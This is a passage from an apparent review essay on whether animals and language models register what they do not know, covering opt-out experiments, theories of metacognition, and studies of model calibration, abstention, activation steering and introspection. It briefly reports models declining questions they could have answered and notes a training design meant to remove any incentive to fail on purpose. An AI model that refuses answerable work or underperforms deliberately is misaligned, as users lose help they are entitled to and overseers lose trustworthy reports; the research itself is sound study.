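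Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, argues that learned associations explain the early experiments but not later ones, such as one in which animals did not learn which of their individual responses had been rewarded. This may be right, but it does not refute Carruthers and Williams, who accept that monkeys make flexible decisions and deny only that those decisions are about the monkeys' own minds.

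A better reply starts from how the monkey tells that its memory is poor. Among the possibilities Hampton describes, the monkey might retrieve the image and respond to how vivid it is, or it might have an internal flag that marks whether a memory is present without showing what the memory contains. Carruthers and Williams's explanation fits the first possibility, where the image itself guides the choice, but not the second, because the flag would carry information only about the memory and not about the picture. If monkeys have such a flag, an observer would have to include it to explain changes in their internal states, and the criterion of economy would no longer favour a purely first-order description. The monkeys would make the same choices in Hampton's experiment with either mechanism.

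Experiments on people give the first-order explanation some support. In 2019, Nicholson, Williams and colleagues gave adults with and without autism an opt-out task like the monkeys' and a task in which they stated how confident they were in their answers. The correlation between performance on the two tasks was close to zero in both groups, though it should have been positive if both tasks used the same self-monitoring. Autistic adults were as good as the others at opting out but worse at judging their confidence. Skill at understanding other people's minds predicted performance on the confidence task but not on the opt-out task.

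Carruthers and Williams concede that opting out might still use a separate, implicit form of metacognition. They propose testing information-seeking more directly by having people search for information while judging their confidence in something else. If searching requires thinking about one's own knowledge, the confidence task should interfere with the search more than an equally difficult task of another kind would. They predict that it will not interfere more.

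### A feeling of not knowing

The philosopher Joëlle Proust defends a middle position, which she calls procedural metacognition. When a name is on the tip of someone's tongue, they feel that it is close and keep trying to remember it. They give up at once on a question that feels hopeless. The feeling is an evaluation of their own mental activity and guides what they do next, but they do not need to form the belief "I know this" or "I do not know this". An animal could regulate its search in the same way without any concept of knowledge.

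Carruthers and Williams object that anything metacognitive must represent a mental state, even if it does so without concepts, in the way that seeing a colour represents the colour. Control alone is not enough, they argue, because attention controls perception without being about perception. Proust can still say that the feeling represents a mental state without being a belief about it.

That distinction matters for McCarthy's claim about programs that reason. A feeling of uncertainty can make the assistant pause or search. To conclude "I do not know Mike's number, but Lisa does, so I should ask Lisa", the assistant needs something it can use as a premise alongside its beliefs about Lisa.

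Carruthers has moved some way towards Proust. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* describes his earlier and later views using a female chimpanzee who hears one male threaten another. Groups of neurons representing the possible winners compete until one group's activity reaches a threshold. If the dominant male threatens an adolescent, the group representing a win for the dominant male quickly reaches the threshold, and she loses interest. If the dominant male's closest rival threatens him, neither group reaches the threshold, and she watches.

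In 2018 Carruthers held that this failure could cause curiosity even if nothing in the animal represented its ignorance. By 2021 he preferred a model in which a separate group of neurons signals ignorance and competes with the others. Curiosity often begins almost immediately, which would be hard to explain if the brain had to wait for every possible answer to fail. He accepts that this signal represents ignorance but considers it a harmless kind of metacognition, because it does only one job and requires no model of a mind.

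*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* proposes that the ignorance signal directly triggers urges to approach, sniff and look, without the animal first posing a question. A single landmark would answer the question "what is around here?", but a young rat's urge to explore a new maze fades gradually, as the maze becomes familiar. The paper also rejects a claim by Louise Goupil and Proust that curiosity is basically explained by a metacognitive feeling. Both sides now accept that something inside a curious animal registers its need for information, but they disagree about how that state works and how much it resembles a belief.

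### How people come to believe that they do not know

Carruthers argues that people learn about their own minds largely by interpreting themselves, with the same ability they use to interpret others. A man who sees his neighbour stop and search her pockets concludes that she does not know where her keys are. He can draw a similar conclusion about himself from his own searching, hesitation and past mistakes. The autism results fit this account, as does the contrast between people's early skill at understanding others, some of which infants already show, and their slow, often inaccurate judgements of their own knowledge.

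Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, described another route in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). People who want to know whether they believe there will be a third world war think about world politics, not about themselves. If they conclude that there will be a war, they can say that they believe it. Similarly, people find out whether they know a telephone number by trying to recall it.

Hampton gives two examples of when each route is useful. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you try to recall it, and you learn something your colleague cannot observe. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you consider your training and what six-year-olds usually ask, and your friend could judge that just as well as you. People probably use both routes.

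Evans's procedure cannot detect an outdated number, and it detects ignorance only if failed recall looks different from successful recall. A language model can always produce some digits, so it would need another sign that they are a guess.

### Asking without reporting, and reporting without asking

Suppose an assistant asks for missing numbers but cannot say whether it knows Mike's number. Haziza would have to say that the assistant either can represent what it knows and only lacks a way to express this, or does not really want to know. Friedman, Carruthers and Proust would expect such systems to exist, because on their accounts a question or a signal can guide the search without a belief about what the system knows.

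Carruthers's and Evans's accounts differ on what would have to change before the system could report its own ignorance. If Carruthers is right that it must interpret itself as it interprets others, it should also have trouble judging whether Pat knows Mike's number, and improving either ability should improve the other. If it can use Evans's procedure, it needs only to understand what knowing is and notice whether recall succeeds, so it could report accurately on itself while still judging Pat poorly.

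Suppose another assistant correctly says that it does not know Mike's number and then dials a guess. The desire-to-know view allows for this, since a system may believe that it is ignorant without wanting to know. Inan (2016) similarly argues in *Curiosity and Ignorance* that awareness of ignorance does not motivate inquiry by itself but can arouse curiosity, which does. Friedman would say that the assistant has no question-directed attitude towards Mike's number. For Proust, the assistant's report probably comes from a different source than the signals that would guide a search.

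The assistant may have reached its report by interpreting itself, perhaps by reasoning that systems like it seldom have private numbers. An observer with the same evidence should then judge equally well. If the assistant instead tried to recall the number and failed, its reports should match its failures more closely than an observer's guesses do, and the only thing missing is a link that makes failure trigger a search.

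## Do language models register what they do not know?

If a language model registers what it does not know, something besides fluency must differ between when it recalls a telephone number and when it makes one up. Researchers have looked for that difference in the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, in the confidence it states when asked, and in its activations.

### Two ways for confidence to go wrong

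Confidence is a system's estimate of the chance that its answer is right, either stated by the system or measured from its internal state. It can fail in calibration or in discrimination. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are right at each confidence level. It discriminates well when it separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

Suppose three assistants each recall ten telephone numbers, and each gets six right:

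| Assistant | Confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 95% for the six right, 90% for the four wrong | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| C | 80% for four right and one wrong, 40% for two right and three wrong | 0 | 0.71 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. For B it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39. The discrimination score (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. C has 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10, so the score is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

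If each assistant looks up any number it gives less than a 70% chance of being right, A looks up all ten, including the six it had right. B looks up none and dials four wrong numbers. C looks up five, which catches three of its four errors. A designer who has B's record can fix the problem by raising the threshold to 92%, but no adjustment will help A, because its confidence is the same for every number. Discrimination therefore matters more for whether a system registers what it does not know. A test that only counts right answers measures neither property. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that such tests treat a confident error and a suitably hedged one alike.

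### From predicting knowledge to finding it inside the model

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the best-known early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in 2022. They had models propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the format suited them. The team also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. These predictions worked well on the kinds of question used in training and partly carried over to other kinds, but were less well calibrated there. The predicted probability of knowing the answer also rose appropriately when the prompt included relevant text.

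These results show that a model's activations carry information about what it knows, since training could extract it, but not that an ordinary model uses this information when deciding whether to answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a case in which models do use an internal signal of what they do not know. They asked small open models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. One of them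 responded to an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", but not to the real "Yellow Submarine".

The team then tested how changing the features affected the models' behavior. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent details about a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The features came from the base model, which had no chat training, so chat training had apparently connected an existing signal to refusal.

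In 2025, researchers traced more of this mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The format of a conversation with a user is enough to activate features that promote a reply such as "I can't answer", so the model refuses by default. When the model recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress this default and it answers. The default remains if the name is unfamiliar. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for an unfamiliar name, the model named a sport more or less at random. The account is incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to say what sport Michael Jordan plays, and most interventions had to be very strong to have any effect.

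### A familiar name and a missing fact

This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model eventually declined to answer. It declined without any suppression when asked about a much less well-known researcher.

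A telephone assistant with this mechanism would be most likely to invent a number for people it knows a lot about. EPILOG could reasonably assume that it would know whether a familiar animal has wings, but this assumption fails for telephone numbers, because most people who know a lot about a celebrity do not know their number.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined how hard such errors are to detect in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They gave two open models 12,293 statements to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". "Chicago" is wrong, but the model has a strong association between Obama and Chicago, and the same association gives the right answer to where he studied. To identify such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the place where the model produces its answer. If this changed the output more than it did for the average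 correct answer, they classed the error as associated with the name. Otherwise they classed it as unassociated, a guess that depended little on the name.

Classifiers that read the activations of LLaMA-3-8B, one of the two models, separated unassociated errors from correct answers with discrimination scores of 0.91 to 0.93. For associated errors, they scored only 0.58 to 0.69, and the probability the model assigned to its answer scored 0.49, no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues concluded that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true.

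After being trained to refuse using 1,000 unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also nearly 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

The sorting method selects errors in which the name has an unusually strong influence, which guarantees some resemblance to correct recall. But these errors also resembled recall in parts of the network that the method had not used. They made up about a sixth of all errors, and a larger share for the most popular subjects, which users are likely to ask about. The study covered only short factual completions by two models of modest size. Within that range, it shows that a model that can register a gap when it has little information can still miss one when it has a strong but misleading association.

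### Does confidence control whether a model answers?

The most thorough test of this question is *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It studied abstention, or declining to answer, using a design similar to Hampton's experiment on monkeys that could decline a memory test. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The team left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time.

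In the first phase, each model answered 1,000 difficult factual questions, such as who won a certain engineering award in 2010. It had to choose one of four options and could not decline to answer. The team used the probability of the chosen option as its measure of the model's internal confidence, after rescaling it on 1,000 separate questions to improve calibration. They also showed the model its answer in a new prompt and had it rate its confidence by choosing one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

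The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although all of them did. The models differed greatly in how often they abstained:

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Right with the option to abstain | Wrong with the option | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% |
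| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% |

Internal confidence from the first phase predicted which questions a model would decline in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or the ease of finding relevant material in Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The team measured confidence before the models could abstain, so the option to abstain could not have influenced it.

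The third phase tested whether changing a model's confidence would change how often it abstained. It used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are open to inspection. The team chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one, which gave a direction from low to high confidence. They then used activation steering, pushing the activations along this direction or against it while the model worked on 500 other questions. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

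The team attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options and 26% to a change in the rule for turning confidence into a choice. The first figure is less informative than it looks because their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstention option. The model abstains when that option is the most probable, so much of the link between the shift and abstention follows from the definition. The steering direction also came from questions that differed in how close the model was to abstaining, so it may partly reflect readiness to abstain as well as doubt about the answer. The first two phases do not have this problem, and all the phases together make the strongest case that confidence guides abstention.

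Steering had much less effect on accuracy. As the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, the share of those answers that were right fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The signal strongly affected whether the model answered, but it was a poor guide to which answers were right.

In the fourth phase, the team told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, and otherwise to choose an option that meant seeking advice from an all-knowing model. As the team raised the threshold from 0 to 100%, the models abstained more, and their first-phase confidence still predicted which questions they declined. But they followed the instruction only loosely. A model that was 80% confident and obeyed exactly would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%. At that confidence, DeepSeek was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was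 about 76%, Qwen at 67%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%. Gemma mostly ignored the original wording of the instruction, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and used one that worked.

### Stated confidence has an influence of its own

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than internal confidence did, with discrimination scores of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. But stated confidence still helped predict abstention in all four models after the team controlled for internal confidence. The two measures were only moderately correlated.

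Kumaran and colleagues see this as a sign that abstention depends on both how strongly the model favours one answer and a second, partly separate evaluation. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer carried information about both kinds of confidence, and each kind accounted for only part of the information there. An assistant might therefore decline to give Mike's number because of an evaluation that is less accurate than the probabilities of the digits.

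The same activations only weakly predicted whether the answer was right, with a discrimination score of 0.59. Any information they held about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention. So the model did not have a better estimate of its own accuracy that it left unused. This fits the results of Cheang and colleagues, since a model that is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to abstain. All of these models answered without writing out any reasoning, and a model that works through a question first may find more reasons to doubt its answer.

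### Training a model to answer "do you know this?"

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to directly improve models' reports of what they know. They asked each trivia question in one conversation and asked in another whether the model knew the answer. For its "yes" to be useful, the model should say it more often for questions it gets right than for those it gets wrong.

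Counting how often a model correctly judges whether it knows an answer can be misleading. A model that gets 90% of questions right will score 90% on this count if it always says "yes". *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people and used such a count for one of its measures. Most of the models fell well short of people on metacognition overall, but a strong model can score well on that measure without distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't.

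Park and colleagues therefore used a sensitivity score from psychology:

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers with a "yes") − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers with a "yes").

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that outputs "yes" every time or at random scores about 0. One that outputs "yes" for 69% of its right answers and 31% of its wrong ones scores about 1.

The researchers trained each model by making many copies with small random changes to the weights and testing every copy. A copy earned two points for a right answer with a "yes", one point for any answer with a "no", and nothing for a wrong answer with a "yes". They then moved the original weights towards the copies that scored best and repeated the process. Rewarding right answers removes the incentive to fail on purpose and then truthfully report not knowing.

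Sensitivity rose in all five small open models. It went from 0.29 to 1.02 in Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.64 to 0.94 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.04 to 0.92 in Gemma3 4B. The improvement carried over to a format not used in training, in which the model could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. In that format, Qwen2.5 3B correctly chose whether to answer on 78% of questions, up from 60%.

The models might have learned only which topics tend to be well known. To check, the team first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, then trained its self-reports on real trivia only. This second round of training raised its sensitivity on the invented events from 0.20 to 0.65. Familiarity from the model's original training can't explain this result, but the names in the questions it had just learned may have become familiar, and the known-name mechanism could respond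 to that familiarity. The result is still encouraging, because training on one body of facts improved the model's reports about another.

### What a refusal is worth

Whether a model should decline to answer depends on the penalty for an error. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, deducts *c* points for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns it *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, so it should answer when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). The threshold is 50% if the penalty is one point, 75% if it is three and 90% if it is nine.

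Under this rule, being able to abstain would not always have improved GPT-4o's score in the abstention study. With a one-point penalty, it would have scored 27 points per hundred questions when it had to answer and only 17 when it could abstain. With a three-point penalty, abstaining would have raised its score from −45 to −10, still below the zero it would have scored by declining every question.

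Park and colleagues also questioned three commercial models that were current at the start of 2026, which answered 85 to 93% of the trivia questions correctly. Their sensitivity was 0.94 for GPT 5.2, 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash. The best small models matched them after training, despite knowing far less. GPT 5.2 said that it knew the answer to about 77% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 88% for Gemini 3 Flash.

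The published figures are enough to calculate how each would have scored, per hundred questions, if a "no" had counted as abstaining:

| Model | Error costs 1 point | Error costs 3 points | Error costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 70 | 47 | −21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 70 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 68 | 46 |

Gemini 3 Flash scores highest when the penalty for errors is small, because it answers many questions correctly and seldom declines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores highest when the penalty is large, but its caution lowers its score when the penalty is small, since it would have been right on 82% of the questions it reported it could not answer. With a one-point penalty, all three models would have scored higher by answering every question, while with a nine-point penalty they all score higher by declining the questions they reported they could not answer. The models might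 have answered differently if told the penalty, and the three companies have since released stronger models, so the table shows how the penalty changes the ranking better than it shows how the leading models compare today.

### A graded signal or a belief?

The results so far could all come from a graded signal, a quantity inside the model that tends to be higher when an answer is right and that makes the model more likely to answer. The belief "I do not know Mike's number", by contrast, is about one particular fact and can be used as a premise in reasoning.

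*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four requirements for a model's report on its internal state to count as introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, must depend causally on that state and must not come from the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state itself before or while reporting it. If someone stimulates a model's activations so that it tends to write "love", it may complete "I am thinking about" with that word without having registered any thought about love. Similarly, a model may write "I don't know" without having registered that it lacks the knowledge. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet the fourth requirement.

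The telephone assistant example suggests some tests. Suppose the assistant knows Mike's job but not his number. A signal that depends only on his name would be the same whether the question is about his job or his number, while a belief that the number is missing would not. If the number then appears in the conversation, that belief should disappear, along with any plan to ask for the number. If an experimenter changes the internal state directly, the assistant's refusal, its reply to "do you know Mike's number?" and its decision to ask Lisa should all change together.

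The known-name features do poorly on these tests. They respond to the name, not the fact. They strongly affected whether Gemma 2 2B refused, but only slightly changed its reply when Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew the name. The confidence in the abstention study is a better candidate because it varies with the question and contributes to both abstention and stated confidence, although the steering experiment measured only abstention. The training by Park and colleagues made two kinds of report agree more often. One state could now drive both, or the model could have learned two separate responses to similar cues. It is also unknown whether an outside model could predict the same errors without access to any such state.

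Steering the confidence of one of these trained models could help to decide between these explanations. If the model's reports of ignorance changed but it answered questions as before, it would probably have separate habits for reporting ignorance and for declining to answer. If both behaviours changed together, and the model also began to ask for the missing fact without being trained to, a single state representing the gap in its knowledge would be the simpler explanation, and McCarthy's criterion of economy would favour ascribing a second-order belief to the model.

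## Is a model's judgement of its knowledge based on its own states?

An assistant that correctly says it does not know Mike's number may have detected that it failed to recall the number, or it may have judged, as a stranger could, that models seldom know private numbers. Confidence would predict errors in both cases, so the experiments in which low confidence led models to abstain do not show where the confidence came from.

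### The observer a model has to beat

A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own states that an observer of its inputs and outputs cannot get. In the usual test, the model and an observer both predict something about the model, such as whether its next answer will be right, and the model passes if it predicts more accurately. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) also requires the information to be present inside the model, in its activations or in the process that picks its tokens.

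The result depends on which observer the model is compared with. The model may easily outperform a classifier that sees only the words of a question. A capable language model trained on thousands of the first model's answers is harder to outperform, because it may have learned that the first model answers questions about football well but often gets dates wrong.

### Why agreement between models can hide private knowledge

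Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made this comparison by predicting whether a model was about to answer correctly. They used three open models of similar size (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B), three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. After marking the answers, they trained simple classifiers to predict from activations whether a particular model, such as Llama, would get a question right. One classifier used Llama's own activations at the end of the question, before Llama had written anything. Others used Qwen's or Gemma's activations as those models processed the same question.

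Across all the questions, classifiers that read a model's own activations had almost no advantage over the outside classifiers. The outside classifiers did as well for all three models in mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions. For the third model, Gemma, using its own activations improved discrimination on factual questions by about 0.02. Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so they may represent questions better.

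Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an advantage of reading a model's own activations. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose Llama and Gemma agree in this way on 80 of 100 questions, and a classifier can predict perfectly from Gemma's activations whether Gemma will answer correctly. If it predicts the same result for Llama, it will be right about Llama 80 times without any information about Llama, which leaves little room for a classifier that reads Llama's own activations to do better.

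The team therefore kept the same classifiers but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions than the outside classifiers in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In mathematics they gave no advantage, and on one of the two datasets the outside classifiers predicted better at most layers. This difference makes sense if success in mathematics depends mainly on how hard the problem is, which any model can assess, while success with facts depends on what a particular model has retained.

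The advantage on factual questions is small. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside classifier and a perfect score. In a version of the test that added a larger fourth model as an observer, the gain in discrimination was 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. The published figures imply that a model's own activations scored about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, where chance is 0.50. At the best layer, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.08.

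The disagreement questions also put the outside classifier at a disadvantage. In the example with 100 questions, the classifier that tracks Gemma's success is wrong about Llama on all 20 questions where the two models differ. Part of the measured advantage may therefore come from the outside classifier being misled, rather than from extra information in the model's own activations. Even so, the advantage would be unlikely to arise so consistently if activations reflected only how hard a question is for everyone, so some of the information in them must be specific to the model.

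That information appeared in the middle layers and grew stronger in later ones, which is consistent with retrieving facts from memory. Much of the overall signal was cruder. When the team replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns, classifiers kept 54 to 75% of their advantage over chance. Familiarity with names, which the known-name features also track, could explain this.

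The researchers built these classifiers, which are not part of the models. They show that Llama's activations contain a little information about its own future failures, but they don't show that Llama uses this information when someone asks whether it knows the answer.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Other experiments test models' own reports. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of a reply or whether they would continue a number sequence with an odd or an even number. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The team then gave each model the actual prompt in a separate conversation and compared its reply with the prediction.

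Before training on their own behaviour, models predicted it about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test for privileged access, the team trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict itself and GPT-4o to predict Llama, using the same number and mix of examples. Llama's predictions were more accurate by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model.

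Binder and colleagues then changed a model's behaviour with further training that contained no questions about the model itself. The model's predictions about itself moved towards its new behaviour, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised a description of its old habits.

However, models failed to predict properties of their long outputs, such as stories, and the training did not carry over to related tasks that require self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model succeeds by simulating itself. It computes the reply it would give and then identifies the property. Like Evans's procedure of trying to recall a number, this uses the model's own states but requires no belief about them until the last step.

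Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised a different worry. Llama might predict itself better than GPT-4o predicts it merely because the two models have different training data and tendencies. A fairer observer would be a model nearly identical to the one being predicted. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started.

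They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differed in a single feature. They measured its preference directly, as

log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2),

and then measured its preference when asked which sentence was better English. If a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a very similar model. They did not. The match grew with the similarity between two models, but there was no further gain when the two were the same model. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

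Near-twins agree so often that few comparisons can reveal private information. Song and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing only sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. They did not train the models in self-report, so their result is consistent with that of Binder and colleagues, whose models predicted themselves well only after training.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found an advantage without such training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

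- predicting a particular word of the model's own coming reply
- predicting its eventual choice in an ethical dilemma, before it has reasoned about the dilemma
- identifying which of five wordings of a question produced one of its replies
- recovering a secret word from clues that another copy of it wrote

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, by a margin that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time. But the average observer is easy to beat, because weak models lower the average. In the published scores, self-prediction beat the average of the ten listed models on the dilemmas (69% to 62%) but not on identifying the question (39% to 43%). Five of the ten scored higher overall than self-prediction.

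A later experiment found that trained models had no advantage in predicting themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports training Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's, using the same kind of data for both. Both models improved considerably, but each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

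### When the question gives the answer away

Some apparent successes can be explained without a rival model. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences with labels calculated from each model's own activations, then asked them to label a new sentence. The researchers took correct answers as evidence that a model can monitor its activations.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, checked whether the sentences alone were enough. They trained a classifier on the numbers that represent each word before the network's layers process it, and it did as well as the models or better. In another version, the original labels tracked whether a sentence described a moral violation, so a model could succeed by noticing the morality of the sentences. When Singh and colleagues used labels with no such pattern, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing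 the most common label.

They found the same weakness in an experiment on conflicting beliefs. A model that had learned that Paris is the capital of France read a text claiming it is Rome, then had to predict a label for how strongly its activations favoured one city over the other. Models chose correctly among three labels 42 to 54% of the time. Classifiers given only the two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", with no indication of a conflict, were correct 48 to 57% of the time.

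Aoki and colleagues ran a related test of whether models can control their own activations without changing their text. A model had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score that the researchers calculated from its activations. Because the sentence was fixed and the model never learned the scoring rule, it could not raise the score by imitating high-scoring sentences. Across four models and three datasets, any control the models showed was small and inconsistent.

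### Inserting a concept into a model's activations

Lindsey's experiments avoid clues in the text by changing the model's activations directly. To obtain a pattern for "bread", for example, the researcher records the activations when the model reads "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. The model then reads that a researcher can insert "thoughts" into its network and will do so in some trials. The researcher either adds the pattern or does nothing, then asks whether the model detects an inserted thought and what it is about. The text is the same either way, so an observer who sees only the prompt cannot tell whether the pattern was added.

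Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before writing the concept's name, and then named the concept correctly. In 100 trials with no insertion, the publicly released models never reported an inserted thought. The insertions did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out a simple tendency to agree.

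In one of the failures, after an insertion of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had affected its output, but the model did not report it. Similarly, a missing number could lead an assistant to guess without saying so.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, from the Qwen and Llama families. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an insertion in 4 to 54% of trials but named the right concept in at most 14%. Three out of four of its wrong guesses were "apple". Wrong guesses were generally everyday, concrete words unrelated to the inserted concept. The models could apparently detect that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

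Their controls also show that the effect is fragile. At many layers, the models were just as likely to say "yes" when asked whether *another* model had received a thought. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where the models said "yes" more often about themselves. Even at those layers, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials at one setting.

Singh and colleagues argue that these models may detect only that something is unusual. In the original design, an unusual state always comes from an insertion, so "something is unusual" and "something was inserted" are correct on the same trials. They added trials in which nothing was inserted but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. When models could choose only between "insertion" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often answered "insertion" on these trials. When they could also choose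 "a change to the text", Llama performed near chance and favoured "insertion", while Qwen mostly answered "nothing".

### Replies from inside the network

Two later studies looked for the mechanism. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Uzay Macar and colleagues traced Gemma 3 27B's detection of inserted concepts to two groups of features. "Gate" features promote the answer "no" by default. Inserting a concept activates earlier features that suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar structure, in which features for a known answer suppress a default refusal. Naming the concept relied on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits the finding that models often detect an insertion but wrongly guess that the concept is "apple".

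The mechanism seems to come from further training after the initial training on text prediction. Before further training, Gemma reported an insertion in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. In another model, whose successive versions are public, the ability to detect insertions first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Further training can also hide this ability. When the team removed the direction in Gemma's activations that promotes refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%.

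Zou, Sun and colleagues designed a stricter task in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026). A prompt contains ten labelled words, and the researchers either add a concept to the activations at one of them or leave all ten unchanged. The model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none", and only its first token counts. A general tendency to say "yes" does not help it choose among the ten words.

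| Model | Correct place when there was an insertion | Correct "none" when there was not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

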